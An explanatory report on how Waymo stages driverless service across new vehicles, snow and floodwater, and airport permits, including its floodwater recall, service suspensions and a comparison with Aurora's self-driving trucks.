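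Waymo should find the causes of faults sooner if it keeps a new car off freeways at first, because it is changing only one thing at a time. If an Ojai brakes oddly on a street that Jaguars have driven for years, engineers can suspect the van first. If it does so on its first freeway trips, they also have to consider the speed, the traffic and the road. The drawback is that Waymo gives up some useful routes.

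### The planned Toyota bZ4X

Waymo's next vehicle could combine even more changes. On 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo announced that they would begin testing and validating a fleet of driverless Toyota bZ4Xs in Japan in 2027 (Toyota, 2026). They plan to take the car to the United Kingdom and other markets in later years. In the announcement, they did not say how long specialists would stay at the wheel.

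The first Toyota bZ4Xs will be new to Waymo and will drive on the left in Japan, where signs and road markings are different. Waymo could separate these changes by learning Japanese roads in a Jaguar first, then comparing the Toyota with the Jaguar on the same streets. If it used only the Toyota, it would find it harder to tell whether a mistake came from the car or the unfamiliar roads.

Toyota will assemble the base car and install Waymo's hardware at its Takaoka plant in Aichi Prefecture, whereas Waymo installs the Ojai's sensors in Arizona. Using one factory could make the cars more consistent, but Waymo will have to check that sensors installed by another company are aimed correctly for its software, since a factory error could affect every car.

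## Snow, ice and floodwater

Waymo can choose when to deploy a new van or send its cars onto freeways, but not when snow falls on streets it already serves. When bad weather arrives, the company has to decide, sometimes within hours, whether to keep its driverless cars running, put specialists in them or suspend the service.

Waymo has tested in snow with people at the wheel for years, first in remote places and more recently in Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis. It announced no similar testing for floodwater. Its driverless cars drove into deep water after the service had opened, and the company responded with a recall and a series of suspensions.

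### What snow and ice change

Snow, ice and slush can stick to the housings around a car's sensors and partly or completely block the sensors. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems in harsh conditions at the Colorado School of Mines, described this problem in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* (2026). Falling snow also interferes with sensors even when they are clean, because flakes reflect some of the lidar's laser pulses before they reach objects farther away. University of Minnesota experts interviewed for MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) said that lidar can help a car locate itself when snow hides the lanes, but works less well while snow is falling.

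When snow hides the lane markings, Waymo's cars can still work out their position using detailed maps and fixed objects such as buildings. The harder problem is that the usable road may no longer match the map. If a plough clears only part of a street, a painted lane may be under a snowbank, and drivers follow each other's tyre tracks. A car that keeps to its mapped lane could end up straddling the two lanes other drivers are using.

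Snowbanks also grow, shrink and move. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer at May Mobility, which runs self-driving vans in Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?*, 2026) that a building's edges stay the same through the seasons but a snowbank's do not. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, warned that a system may not understand signs half covered in snow unless its training included such signs.

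Better sensors cannot restore the grip a car loses on a slippery road. If the car can slow at only 2 m/s², it needs about 61 metres to stop from 35 mph, about the same as from 65 mph on a dry road. On a dry road it would stop from 35 mph in 17 metres, but to stop in that distance on the slippery road it would have to drive at about 19 mph. A 10% downhill slope would roughly halve the car's deceleration on the slippery road and lengthen the stop from 35 mph to about 120 metres. The tyres also need grip to steer, so a car braking as hard as it can has little left for swerving.

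Low grip also makes a specialist less effective. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck at 35 mph, and the specialist starts braking 40 metres away. On a dry road, the car stops with more than 20 metres to spare. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², it hits the truck at about 21 mph. Specialists on icy roads therefore have to take over much earlier, often before they can tell whether the system would slow down by itself.

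### Heated sensors and estimates of grip

Waymo's sixth-generation system has heating elements and automated cleaning to keep its sensors clear, so that a car doesn't have to pull over. Waymo described these features in *Creating an all-weather Driver*, published in October 2025. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's weather work, has also said that the sensors will have wipers. Clean lenses matter more on the Ojai because it has far fewer cameras than the Jaguar.

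Cold can limit driverless operation even when the sensors are clean. May Mobility's sensors are not rated for use below 0°F (−18°C), so people drive its vans on colder days. Waymo says its system already works in freezing temperatures, but it has not published a minimum operating temperature.

The system also has to estimate how slippery the road is. Waymo says its AI can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surfaces, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Waymo has not explained its method in detail. Cars commonly estimate grip by comparing how fast the wheels turn with how fast the car is moving, because a braked wheel that turns too slowly is sliding. This works only when the car is braking or accelerating hard enough, so a car crossing a patch of ice at a steady speed may not detect it.

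Zhu called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Chen was more confident in The Verge's *Is Waymo ready for winter?* He said the system then in service could handle challenges such as black ice, and pointed to freezing weather in Austin. They may both be right if Waymo's cars can stay under control after they start to slip. But a cold spell in Austin is weak evidence for a Minneapolis winter, when roads can stay icy for weeks.

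Waymo's cars share warnings about slippery spots. The company has used its fleet as mobile weather stations for several years, because most weather stations are at airports and can miss conditions elsewhere. The weather at San Francisco's airport, for example, can differ significantly from the weather in the Sunset district (Waymo, 2022). A shared warning helps only the cars that reach an icy patch after the first one, and it can soon be out of date. Melted snow often refreezes overnight in Denver, as The Denver Gazette (2025) noted when Waymo announced its plans for the city.

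Waymo operates mostly in warm cities and has little data on snow, so it also relies on simulation, which engineers can run even in summer. The Verge reported that Waymo makes up for the shortage with generative models, which can produce artificial scenes. The company has simulated snow on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, after a storm in early 2025 that it described as a once-in-a-century event.

Making a simulated street look snowy is easier than making a simulated car slide like a real one. If engineers assume the car can slow at 3 m/s² when the real figure is 2, the simulated car stops from 35 mph in 41 metres, but the real one needs 61. Waymo's closed-course tests include how its cars respond to losing traction on ice, and the company can use the results to correct its simulations.

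### Winter testing with people at the wheel

Waymo began testing in snow long before it had a driverless service. Google tested modified Lexus cars on public roads around Lake Tahoe in 2012, according to Fortune (2017). In 2017 Waymo took its Chrysler Pacifica minivans to Michigan. Waymo (2017) said the snow there ranges from powder to slanting sleet and leaves anything from solid banks to thin ice on the roads.

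By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada and upstate New York. That distance could be enough for engineers to see many kinds of snow and find the system's common mistakes, but, like California's 25,000-mile minimum, it is far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. Waymo did not say how many of those miles the system drove by itself or how often a person took over.

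The company then moved its winter testing to cities where it planned to carry passengers.

| City | Start of local driving | Most recent stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | September 2025, with people at the wheel of about a dozen cars | Driverless public rides from 1 September 2026 |
| Detroit | People driving by hand at first | Driverless testing downtown from early October 2026 |
| Minneapolis | November 2025, with a mix of Jaguars and Ojais | People at the wheel in January 2026 |

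Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told Westword that the winter had brought heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. On 3 March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in Denver, Detroit, New York and three other cities. Like the company's freeway videos, these videos do not show how often a specialist had to help.

In all three cities in the table, Waymo was learning new streets and new weather at the same time, partly in a new van, which makes the cause of a mistake harder to find. Waymo couldn't use its years of driverless driving in Phoenix to isolate the cause, because Phoenix has almost no snow.

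The mixture also makes it hard to say that Waymo brought specialists back because of snow, since it normally starts with people at the wheel in a new city, even a warm one. The earlier trips to the Upper Peninsula and the Sierra are better evidence, because Waymo was not preparing to launch a service in either place and went there for the snow.

Waymo took the specialists out of some of its Detroit cars just before winter. Kast's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026) reported the start of driverless testing on 7 October. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the coming season as one of the toughest tests for Waymo and for Tesla, which relies on cameras alone. Waymo may have decided that the previous winter's supervised testing was enough for Detroit's snow, or it may plan to keep its driverless cars off the road when snow falls.

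### Denver's dry test winter

Denver gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, which had been the coldest city in Waymo's public service. Waymo brought about a dozen Jaguars and Ojais to Denver in September 2025 with people at the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025). It planned to open the service there early in 2026.

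Denver had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, so Waymo's cars got little practice in local snow. Waymo told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would help its whole fleet handle harsher conditions (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). By March the company expected to open in Denver later in the year, but it did not attribute the delay to the lack of snow.

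Waymo's argument is reasonable for skills that don't depend on the city. A car that learns to recognise slush in Buffalo should recognise it in Denver. Local experience matters more for knowing which streets Denver ploughs first, where snowbanks narrow the road and where melted snow refreezes at junctions.

Waymo also had practical problems to solve, such as finding places to pick people up around snowbanks and charging its cars in freezing weather. These problems matter more when no driver can get out and help a passenger through the snow.

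The specialists left during the summer. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon." Here's what you should know* that by late August, Waymo employees had been riding in driverless Ojais for more than a month and many cars were driving around empty. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that the first selected members of the public could ride on 1 September and that Waymo added others on a rolling basis. The driverless trips before the launch therefore showed how the cars handled Denver's streets in summer, and Waymo had to judge their performance in snow mostly from supervised driving elsewhere, closed courses and simulation.

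Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026) reported that the launch area left out freeways and Denver's airport. The cars therefore at least did not begin their first driverless winter in Denver driving at 65 mph. Waymo said it planned to add both within months, which could be in the middle of the snow season.

Waymo should now be able to test how weather affects its driving in Denver more clearly than it could a year ago, because it can compare an Ojai's trip in snow with an earlier driverless trip on the same route when it was dry.

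### What happens when snow falls in Denver

Waymo has not said exactly what its Denver service will do in snow. At the launch, the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. By early December, there appeared to be no published report of a driverless Waymo carrying passengers through snow in Denver, or of the company suspending service there because of snow.

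Waymo's general statements suggest that it would run in some snow and stop in worse conditions. When Waymo served only five cities, spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive that it would "pause operations" in weather its technology couldn't handle. Waymo has since promised "clear guidelines" based on local conditions. It also told the Minnesota Star Tribune that some weather should keep any driver off the road and that it would follow local guidance.

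Waymo has not published the guidelines, so riders cannot know whether two inches of snow on ploughed streets would stop the service. The threshold may differ by city, since snow that barely slows traffic in Minneapolis could stop it in Atlanta.

None of these statements mentions bringing specialists back for a storm. That would be difficult, because snow affects every car in a city at once. Waymo can test a new van with a small group of trained employees, but to supervise its whole Denver service it would need a specialist for each of its dozens of cars. These specialists would have to be available at short notice and travel to the depot through the snow.

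May Mobility turns to human drivers in bad weather. Its vans in Eden Prairie, a Minneapolis suburb, drove themselves about 60% of the time in late 2025, with an employee on board who could take over. During a snowstorm on 9 December, people drove the vans all day. The change was fairly easy because the company already had staff in the vehicles, while a driverless operator would have to find drivers first.

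If conditions worsen during a trip, the car itself has to stop safely. Waymo compared this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass, TNW reported. The company has some experience of this, as its cars pulled over in fog in 2023, according to The Denver Gazette. But in a sudden snow squall, many cars could need a place to stop at once, when snowbanks may have covered the kerb. Their requests for help could also reach the small remote assistance team within a few minutes of each other.

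Regulators in some places restrict Waymo's choice of weather limits. Its California permit prohibits driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. In the European Union, regulators approve a system's weather limits as part of its operational design domain, and the car must stop safely when it reaches them. Waymo began preparing in autumn 2026 to map Munich for a service it wants to run by late 2027, so it will have to define those limits for a European regulator.

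### Floodwater and recall 26E026

Waymo included flooding in its freeway tests, but it does not appear to have announced a separate supervised stage for flooded roads. California had approved Waymo's driverless cars for all rain, but a road can be flooded even when the rain is light or has eased.

Floodwater is hard to judge because its surface hides its depth and the road below. It also lifts the car. A car that weighs 2.3 tonnes and has an underside of 9 square metres will float once the water rises about 26 centimetres above the underside, if none has leaked in. At half that height, the tyres carry half the car's weight and have roughly half their normal grip. A current can push the car sideways before it floats.

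On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The fault was in how the cars responded to floodwater on higher-speed roads, so better flood detection alone would not have fixed it. Waymo did not publish the cause, but one possibility is that the system gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

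Waymo restricted its fleet on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The restrictions served as an interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one. In its acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

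The interim remedy did not prevent another incident. On 20 May an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta and got stuck, TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. Weather controls help only if Waymo recognises the risk in time, and a blocked drain can flood one underpass while nearby streets stay clear.

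By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Waymo was updating its software for flooded roads at the time, according to Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). Waymo did not announce that specialists would return to the passenger service in these cities. It waited for the weather and roads to improve, even though the permanent fix was unfinished.

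### Suspending the service

Waymo had already suspended service because of floods. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company paused its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 after a severe flash flood warning. Waymo resumed service once the danger had passed, then suspended it twice more in November 2026.

| Date | Place | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
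| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Temporary pause |
| 20 April 2026 | A road with a 40 mph limit | Empty car kept going towards deep water | Fleet restrictions, then a recall |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Empty car stuck in floodwater | Pauses in Atlanta and other southern cities |
| November 2026, reported on the 18th | San Francisco | Several cars blocked traffic on flooded streets | Temporary pause |
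| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | Pause before the worst weather |

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, reported a different problem from the one in the recall. In the November incident, several cars could not get through the water and caused traffic jams. A car that stops before deep water avoids the danger in the recall, but several stopped cars can block buses and emergency vehicles during a storm. To solve both problems, the system would have to recognise the flood early enough to take another route.

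Less than a week later, on 22 November, Waymo announced ahead of a storm that it would stop Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day because of severe rain forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reported that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. The pause meant that Waymo did not have to rely on each car carrying passengers to recognise a flooded street in time.

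During a rare flood, suspending service is probably safer than bringing specialists back. It protects everyone who would have been in or near the cars, and Waymo doesn't need to keep hundreds of trained drivers on standby for a few days a year. But riders lose their transport, and Waymo gathers less evidence about the conditions that stopped it. A few supervised cars on closed or carefully chosen flooded roads could provide that evidence without carrying the public.

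Suspending service is much less practical for ordinary snow than for floodwater. A Minneapolis service that stopped whenever there was snow on the roads could be unavailable for much of the winter, when riders may otherwise have to wait for a bus in the cold. Waymo therefore has a stronger reason to pay for several winters of supervised testing in snow than for similar testing in floodwater, even if it still suspends service in the worst storms.

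## Airports: supervision required by the site owner

Waymo had been carrying the public around San Francisco without a specialist at the wheel since late 2022. In September 2025, the city's airport agreed to let the company's cars drive themselves on its roads, but required a specialist at the wheel at first. Waymo already knew the cars, the software and the region's weather, and airport traffic is much slower than freeway traffic.

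Driving at airport kerbs is difficult despite the low speeds. Airports also own their roads, so they can turn away a car that the state has already approved. Both factors mattered at Phoenix Sky Harbor, San José and San Francisco, but only San Francisco publicly made supervision a condition of entry.

### What makes the kerb difficult

Waymo called the Phoenix terminals a "very complex driving environment" (Ryan, 2023, *Waymo driverless vehicles starts overnight curbside service at Sky Harbor airport*). The company had given some of the reasons a year earlier, in *Making air travel more convenient at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (Waymo, 2022). Its system had to recognise pedestrians with different kinds of luggage and learn how other drivers behave at airports. A loaded trolley can hide most of the person pushing it, and people often step into the road to reach the boot of a car.

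Double parking is also a problem because the system has to determine whether a car stopped ahead in the second lane is queuing or unloading. Waiting behind a car that is unloading adds to the blockage, while pulling around a queue may cut off other drivers. Police sometimes direct traffic by hand, so the system must also determine which car an officer is waving at and whether the gesture overrides a sign.

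At many terminals, the departures road runs above the arrivals road. The upper deck can block satellite signals, and both roads have the same position on a flat map, so a satellite fix may not show which level a car is on. Waymo's cars can locate themselves from nearby structures instead. A passenger's phone may have more trouble, so a fixed meeting point is useful. At Phoenix's Terminals 3 and 4, riders meet the car on level 1 at the outer kerb, by south door 8. Airport rules allow the car to wait there for only four minutes, according to Waymo's *Phoenix airport service*.

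A serious crash is less likely at these low speeds. A car braking hard from 15 mph stops in about 3 metres, compared with 60 metres from 65 mph, though even a slow car can injure a pedestrian. A blocked road is probably the more common danger. A car that stalls for ten minutes in a lane carrying 600 cars an hour holds up about 100 others, and airport roads have few side streets where they can turn off.

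Doug Yakel, a spokesperson for San Francisco's airport, said the early phases were about "addressing the unknown", such as a vehicle stalling in the middle of a roadway and how to recover it (Pena, 2025, *Waymo set to bring robotaxi services to SFO*). Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports* reported that Waymo's cars have a second computer that takes over if the first one fails. That makes a stall less likely, but the airport still needs to know who will move a stopped car and how soon.

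A specialist can usually drive a stalled car away if its brakes and steering still work. Supervised trips are therefore a safe way to start, but staff learn little from them about how long recovering an empty car would take unless they rehearse it.

### Permission from the landlord

Waymo's state permits did not give it access to airport property, so it needed each airport's agreement and notified the California Public Utilities Commission when it had one. Its letter about San José is dated 15 September 2025, and *Notice of Waymo Operation at San Francisco International Airport* (Davidson, 2025) followed nine days later. Both letters cite a condition of Waymo's state certificate. They are only a few sentences long and contain no test results, which suggests that the Commission left decisions about airport access to the airports.

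An airport can also consider matters that a safety regulator would leave out, such as congestion, which kerb each company may use and the effects on workers. It can set limits on all of these in a permit, and a company that wants to carry the airport's passengers has a strong reason to accept them.

### Phoenix: trains first, then terminals

Waymo started driving at Sky Harbor in May 2022 with specialists on board. It concentrated on the 44th Street station of the Sky Train, a free train to the terminals. Waymo employees were the first to hail rides between the station and Downtown Phoenix. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) says the specialists were there "at first" to help the company learn from the airport's busy roads and crowded parking lots.

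According to the same announcement, employees would begin driverless trips in Downtown Phoenix within weeks. Waymo was therefore treating the airport as a separate step, although the Jaguar was also fairly new to Downtown, which may explain some of the caution.

In early November 2022, Trusted Testers, who were members of the public, began paying for airport trips with a specialist in the driver's seat. On 16 December, Waymo removed the specialist and let anyone hail a ride between the station and Downtown (Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport, 2022). Neither Waymo nor the airport announced an intermediate stage in which only employees rode without a specialist.

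Waymo apparently chose to include the supervised stage. The company presented it as part of its own plan, and the airport did not describe it as a requirement, though their private agreement may have required it. The evidence for ending supervision is vague. The airport later wrote that driverless service followed "successful operations" with specialists, while Waymo (2022) cited its usual readiness assessment, including collision avoidance tests. Neither published how often specialists had taken over.

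Waymo took another year to reach the terminals. On 14 December 2023 it began kerbside service at Terminals 3 and 4 for selected riders, but only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. By then it was providing more than a thousand rides a week at the airport's train stations, the Queen Creek Sun Times reported. Chad Makovsky, the airport's aviation director, told ABC15 that the partnership had allowed the airport "to develop confidence in the technology".

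Waymo announced limits on hours and riders at the terminals instead of a return of specialists. Night-only service avoided the busiest periods, when double parking and crowds are worst. In June 2024, employees could use the kerbs at any hour, while the public had to wait until 10 p.m., according to Waymo's *Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger* (2024). The public got the same access on 27 August, the date The Copper Courier (2024) gives for the announcement.

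The airport seems to have influenced the pace of the expansion. Its spokesperson told Andrews (2024), in *Phoenix airport becomes first to offer 24-hour AV transport*, that the airport had gradually increased the percentage of trips that could go to the terminal kerbs. This gave it time to understand the technology and work with the companies that provide rides there. Full service at the terminals began 20 months after the first driverless public rides at the train station.

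### San José: straight to driverless testing

On 4 September 2025, before the final tests, San José Mineta International Airport (2025) announced that Waymo could operate commercially on its property. Under the plan, which included no stage with specialists, the company would begin with driverless tests carrying its own employees, then open the service to the public later in the year.

Specialists probably supervised some earlier trips at the airport. Pena reported that testing had already gone on for months, and Mookie Patel, the airport's aviation director, told Pena that staff had worked with Waymo "for quite some time" to understand kerb access and other constraints. Waymo may therefore have finished most of its supervised testing before the permit, but there is no sign that the airport required that testing.

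The public service opened on 12 November 2025, ten weeks after the permit and on the same day as Waymo's first public freeway rides. Cars could pick up at the ground transportation centres of both San José terminals from the start, whereas in Phoenix Waymo had begun at a train station and then served the terminals only at night.

San José's airport is easier to drive at than a large hub. It handled nearly 12 million passengers in 2024, and Patel credited its simple layout for Waymo's arrival. Waymo also had three years of experience in Phoenix. The airport did not publish the criteria the employee trips had to meet before the public could ride. Patel called the cars "very safe" and noted that they kept to the speed limit, which is one of the easier parts of driving at a terminal.

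### San Francisco: a specialist written into the permit

Waymo took longer to gain access to San Francisco's airport. Mission Local (2025) described a two-year struggle before the airport let the company map its roads in March 2025. The mapping permit lasted 30 days and could be extended for another 30. A human had to control the cars at all times, no more than two could map at once, and they could not carry the public. *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways* (San Francisco Mayor's Office, 2025) also reported that Waymo would share vehicle tracking data.

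On 16 September the airport granted a second permit, for testing and a pilot service. San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* listed its three phases:

1. The system drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
2. The cars drive without a specialist and carry Waymo employees and designated airport staff.
3. Waymo customers pay for driverless rides.

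Yakel said the first phase would carry no passengers. In the second, airport staff could ride and watch what happened at the kerb, so the airport could check the service for itself. In Phoenix and San José, the announced employee trips were for Waymo's staff.

The airport had to approve the start of paid service separately, KQED reported, and its officials met with Waymo every week to discuss progress. The permit came with safety and reporting conditions. Although the airport's concerns are broadly known, neither it nor the mayor's office announced a minimum number of trips, a limit on stalled cars or any other target Waymo had to meet before leaving a phase.

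Paid service for selected riders began on 29 January 2026, according to San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026). The announcement dates the start of the pilot to September 2025 but gives no date for the change from the first phase to the second. Together, the two phases took at most about 19 weeks.

The airport was also more cautious than San José's about where it permitted pick-ups. Waymo's cars stopped at the kerb on level 1 of the Rental Car Center, and passengers took the AirTrain to the terminals. Waymo (2026) planned to add the terminals later. Pena reported that Uber and Lyft drivers could already drop people off there.

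| | Phoenix Sky Harbor | San José | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | May to December 2022 | None in the plan announced with the permit | Phase 1 of the permit, from September 2025 or soon after |
| Driverless trips for staff only | None announced before the 2022 opening | Between September and November 2025 | Phase 2, including airport staff; start date not announced |
| First driverless public rides | 16 December 2022 | 12 November 2025 | 29 January 2026 |
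| First public pick-up point | 44th Street train station | Terminals A and B | Rental Car Center |
| Who required a specialist | Apparently Waymo alone | No published requirement | The airport |

San José and San Francisco make a good comparison because they gave Waymo permission in the same month, for the same service area. San Francisco's airport is much busier, which is a reason for more testing. But Waymo did not serve the terminal kerbs there at first, so harder driving is unlikely to explain the whole difference in testing. The airport's wish to see the cars work on its own property probably explains much of it.

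Waymo might have chosen to put specialists on San Francisco's airport roads, as it had in Phoenix, but the permit required it to. Even if Waymo's Safety Board had been satisfied with the evidence from Phoenix, the company could not have gone straight to driverless trips.

### The Teamsters' objection

The Teamsters union, which represents many delivery drivers, had been trying to keep driverless vehicles out of its members' work. In 2024 it supported a California bill to require a driver in vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year the union and its allies in the legislature turned to commercial deliveries.

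The mapping permit for San Francisco's airport prohibited Waymo from using an autonomous vehicle to move "commercial goods" on the property. According to Mission Local, this was a concession to keep the union from fighting the deal. Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader, then praised the city and the airport for "commonsense implementation" that took safety and jobs into account.

The concession protected delivery drivers but not taxi and ride-hail drivers, who compete with Waymo for passengers, and it was unrelated to how safely the cars drive. When San Diego's transit agency raised the effect on taxi drivers, the Public Utilities Commission's staff would not consider it. But an airport can bargain over such matters, so its conditions can reflect local politics as well as evidence about the cars.

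### Airport trips without freeways

California's November 2026 order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways did not cover airport roads. The Associated Press reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix. None of the three airports appears to have withdrawn its permission, so the cars could still use the kerbs but had to reach them on ordinary streets.

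Waymo had already shown at Sky Harbor that an airport service can work without freeways. It carried the public there for almost three years before it opened freeway rides. Many trips in Phoenix, such as the one to northern Scottsdale, became slower again.

The loss was greater for long trips in the Bay Area. When San José's service opened, Mayor Matt Mahan promoted rides from the airport "up 280 to San Francisco", which is roughly 40 miles. That trip takes 40 minutes at an average of 60 mph, but 96 minutes at 25 mph on city streets, even if the street route is the same length. Few people with a flight to catch would choose the slower trip. The San Francisco airport is about 13 miles from the city centre, so at the same speeds the trip takes 13 minutes by freeway and 31 by street.

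Waymo would also need more cars to carry the same number of passengers, because a car that takes 96 minutes for a trip instead of 40 can make fewer than half as many of those trips in a day.

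## What other operators did when roads, vehicles or weather changed

Aurora Innovation, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Less than three weeks later, it put a person there because its truck manufacturer asked it to. Over the following year, it added night driving, rain, new highways and a new truck model, so its record is a good test of whether Waymo's practices are typical.

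On new roads, Aurora also starts with a human supervisor and ends the supervision after an internal review. But a person often stayed in the driver's seat of Aurora's trucks after the company had decided nobody needed to be there. Tesla's taxi service in Austin offers a narrower comparison. Aurora and Tesla are both American, and their choices are poor evidence of how Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai, which work under different permits, introduce new cars.

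### An observer at the manufacturer's request

Aurora (2025) announced its driverless service after closing its safety case, which it requires before a truck runs on public roads without a person behind the wheel. It started with one Class 8 truck. On some trips an observer rode in the back of the cab, out of reach of the controls.

On 16 May, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2025), explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* why the company was moving its observer to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which owns the truck brands Peterbilt and Kenworth, wanted someone there because its base vehicle contained "certain prototype parts". Urmson was "confident this is not required" for safety, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case, but Aurora agreed out of respect for a long-time partner.

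Urmson also pointed to more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route, but that is very little evidence about a prototype part's reliability. At 65 mph, a truck covers 6,000 miles in about 92 hours, and a part that fails on average once every 1,000 hours would have only a 9% chance of failing in that time. PACCAR could therefore have thought highly of Aurora's software and still wanted more evidence about its own hardware.

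Aurora did not name the parts, so outsiders cannot tell how much a person in the driver's seat would help if one of them failed. That person might be able to turn the wheel by hand if a steering motor stopped working, but could do much less if a fault disabled every means of steering.

Accounts of the observer's role also differ. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer would be able to intervene if needed. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the Aurora Driver, the company's driving system, would remain responsible for everything, including pulling over. Both accounts can be true if the observer was able to take over but Aurora did not rely on them to do so. Aurora calls the people who supervise its other trucks "vehicle operators", not observers.

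Aurora kept counting these trips as driverless, and Aurora (2026) reported a total of nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Only about 1.4% of those miles came before Urmson's post, so someone in the driver's seat could probably have taken over on nearly all the rest. Waymo's driverless miles do not include miles driven with such a person in the driver's seat.

In July 2025, Aurora told analysts that its system had needed no interventions since the observer moved to the front seat. If that remained true for the following year, the miles driven with the observer there are better evidence than ordinary supervised driving, in which the human may step in early. But Aurora had driven only about 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2025, so its statement covered a small part of the eventual mileage.

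A longer record of good driving might not have let Aurora remove the observer. In Aurora's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Urmson said that Aurora was already comfortable without one, and that he expected PACCAR to agree when it launched its own truck platform for self-driving systems. He called the cost of the observer minimal because Aurora was running so few trucks. That cost would matter more in a fleet of hundreds, since saving the cost of a driver is one of the main reasons to buy a driverless truck.

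### Adding night and rain

At launch, Aurora's driverless trucks ran only by day and in dry weather. They could run about eight hours a day, enough for one 400-mile round trip between Dallas and Houston.

Aurora (2025) announced on 30 July, about three months after the launch, that it had added night driving on that route. It had three driverless trucks by then. The company says its long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away in the dark. A truck at 65 mph covers 450 metres in about 15 seconds.

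Darkness makes some rare hazards much harder to handle. Urmson's example was a pedestrian lying in the road, which he thought he had never seen while driving. It was among the last problems Aurora solved before its daytime launch, and he expected it to be harder at night and harder still in rain. A supervised truck could drive for years without meeting that hazard, so Aurora must have relied mainly on staged or simulated tests to judge how its trucks would handle it.

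Waymo has not described a separate supervised stage for night driving. Aurora's more cautious approach suits a service that had opened only in daylight. It is also easier for a freight company to limit its hours, because a load can wait until morning, unlike most taxi passengers.

Rain took longer. In July 2025, Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, told analysts that someone riding in the truck in the rain would wonder why the company had not launched it yet. Aurora still wanted to finish its validation, which it planned to do by the end of the year. On 11 February 2026, it announced in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that it had approved driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind. The approval therefore came up to six months after the truck had seemed ready to Urmson.

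During 2025, bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time. For most of that period, the trucks had an observer in the driver's seat, but Aurora did not use the observer to justify running them in the rain. This supports Aurora's claim that it did not rely on the observer for safety, because a company that saw the observer as a backup driver could have treated the wet trips as supervised ones and kept hauling freight.

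Waymo also suspends service when streets may flood, but only on a few days a year. Aurora had a much stronger financial reason to solve its weather problem. In May the company was still preparing to validate driverless operation in "more severe rain", so its February approval had left out some conditions.

### New highways

Aurora's approach to new routes is the closest match to Waymo's. Aurora began supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, in February 2026. It approved the route for driverless operation at the end of March, within six weeks of starting them, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

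The route is more than 400 miles long and passes through the Waco, Austin and San Antonio areas. A single truck driving it one way every day would cover about 17,000 miles in six weeks. Aurora did not say how many trucks it used, so the total mileage could be several times higher. It also did not say how often the operators took over.

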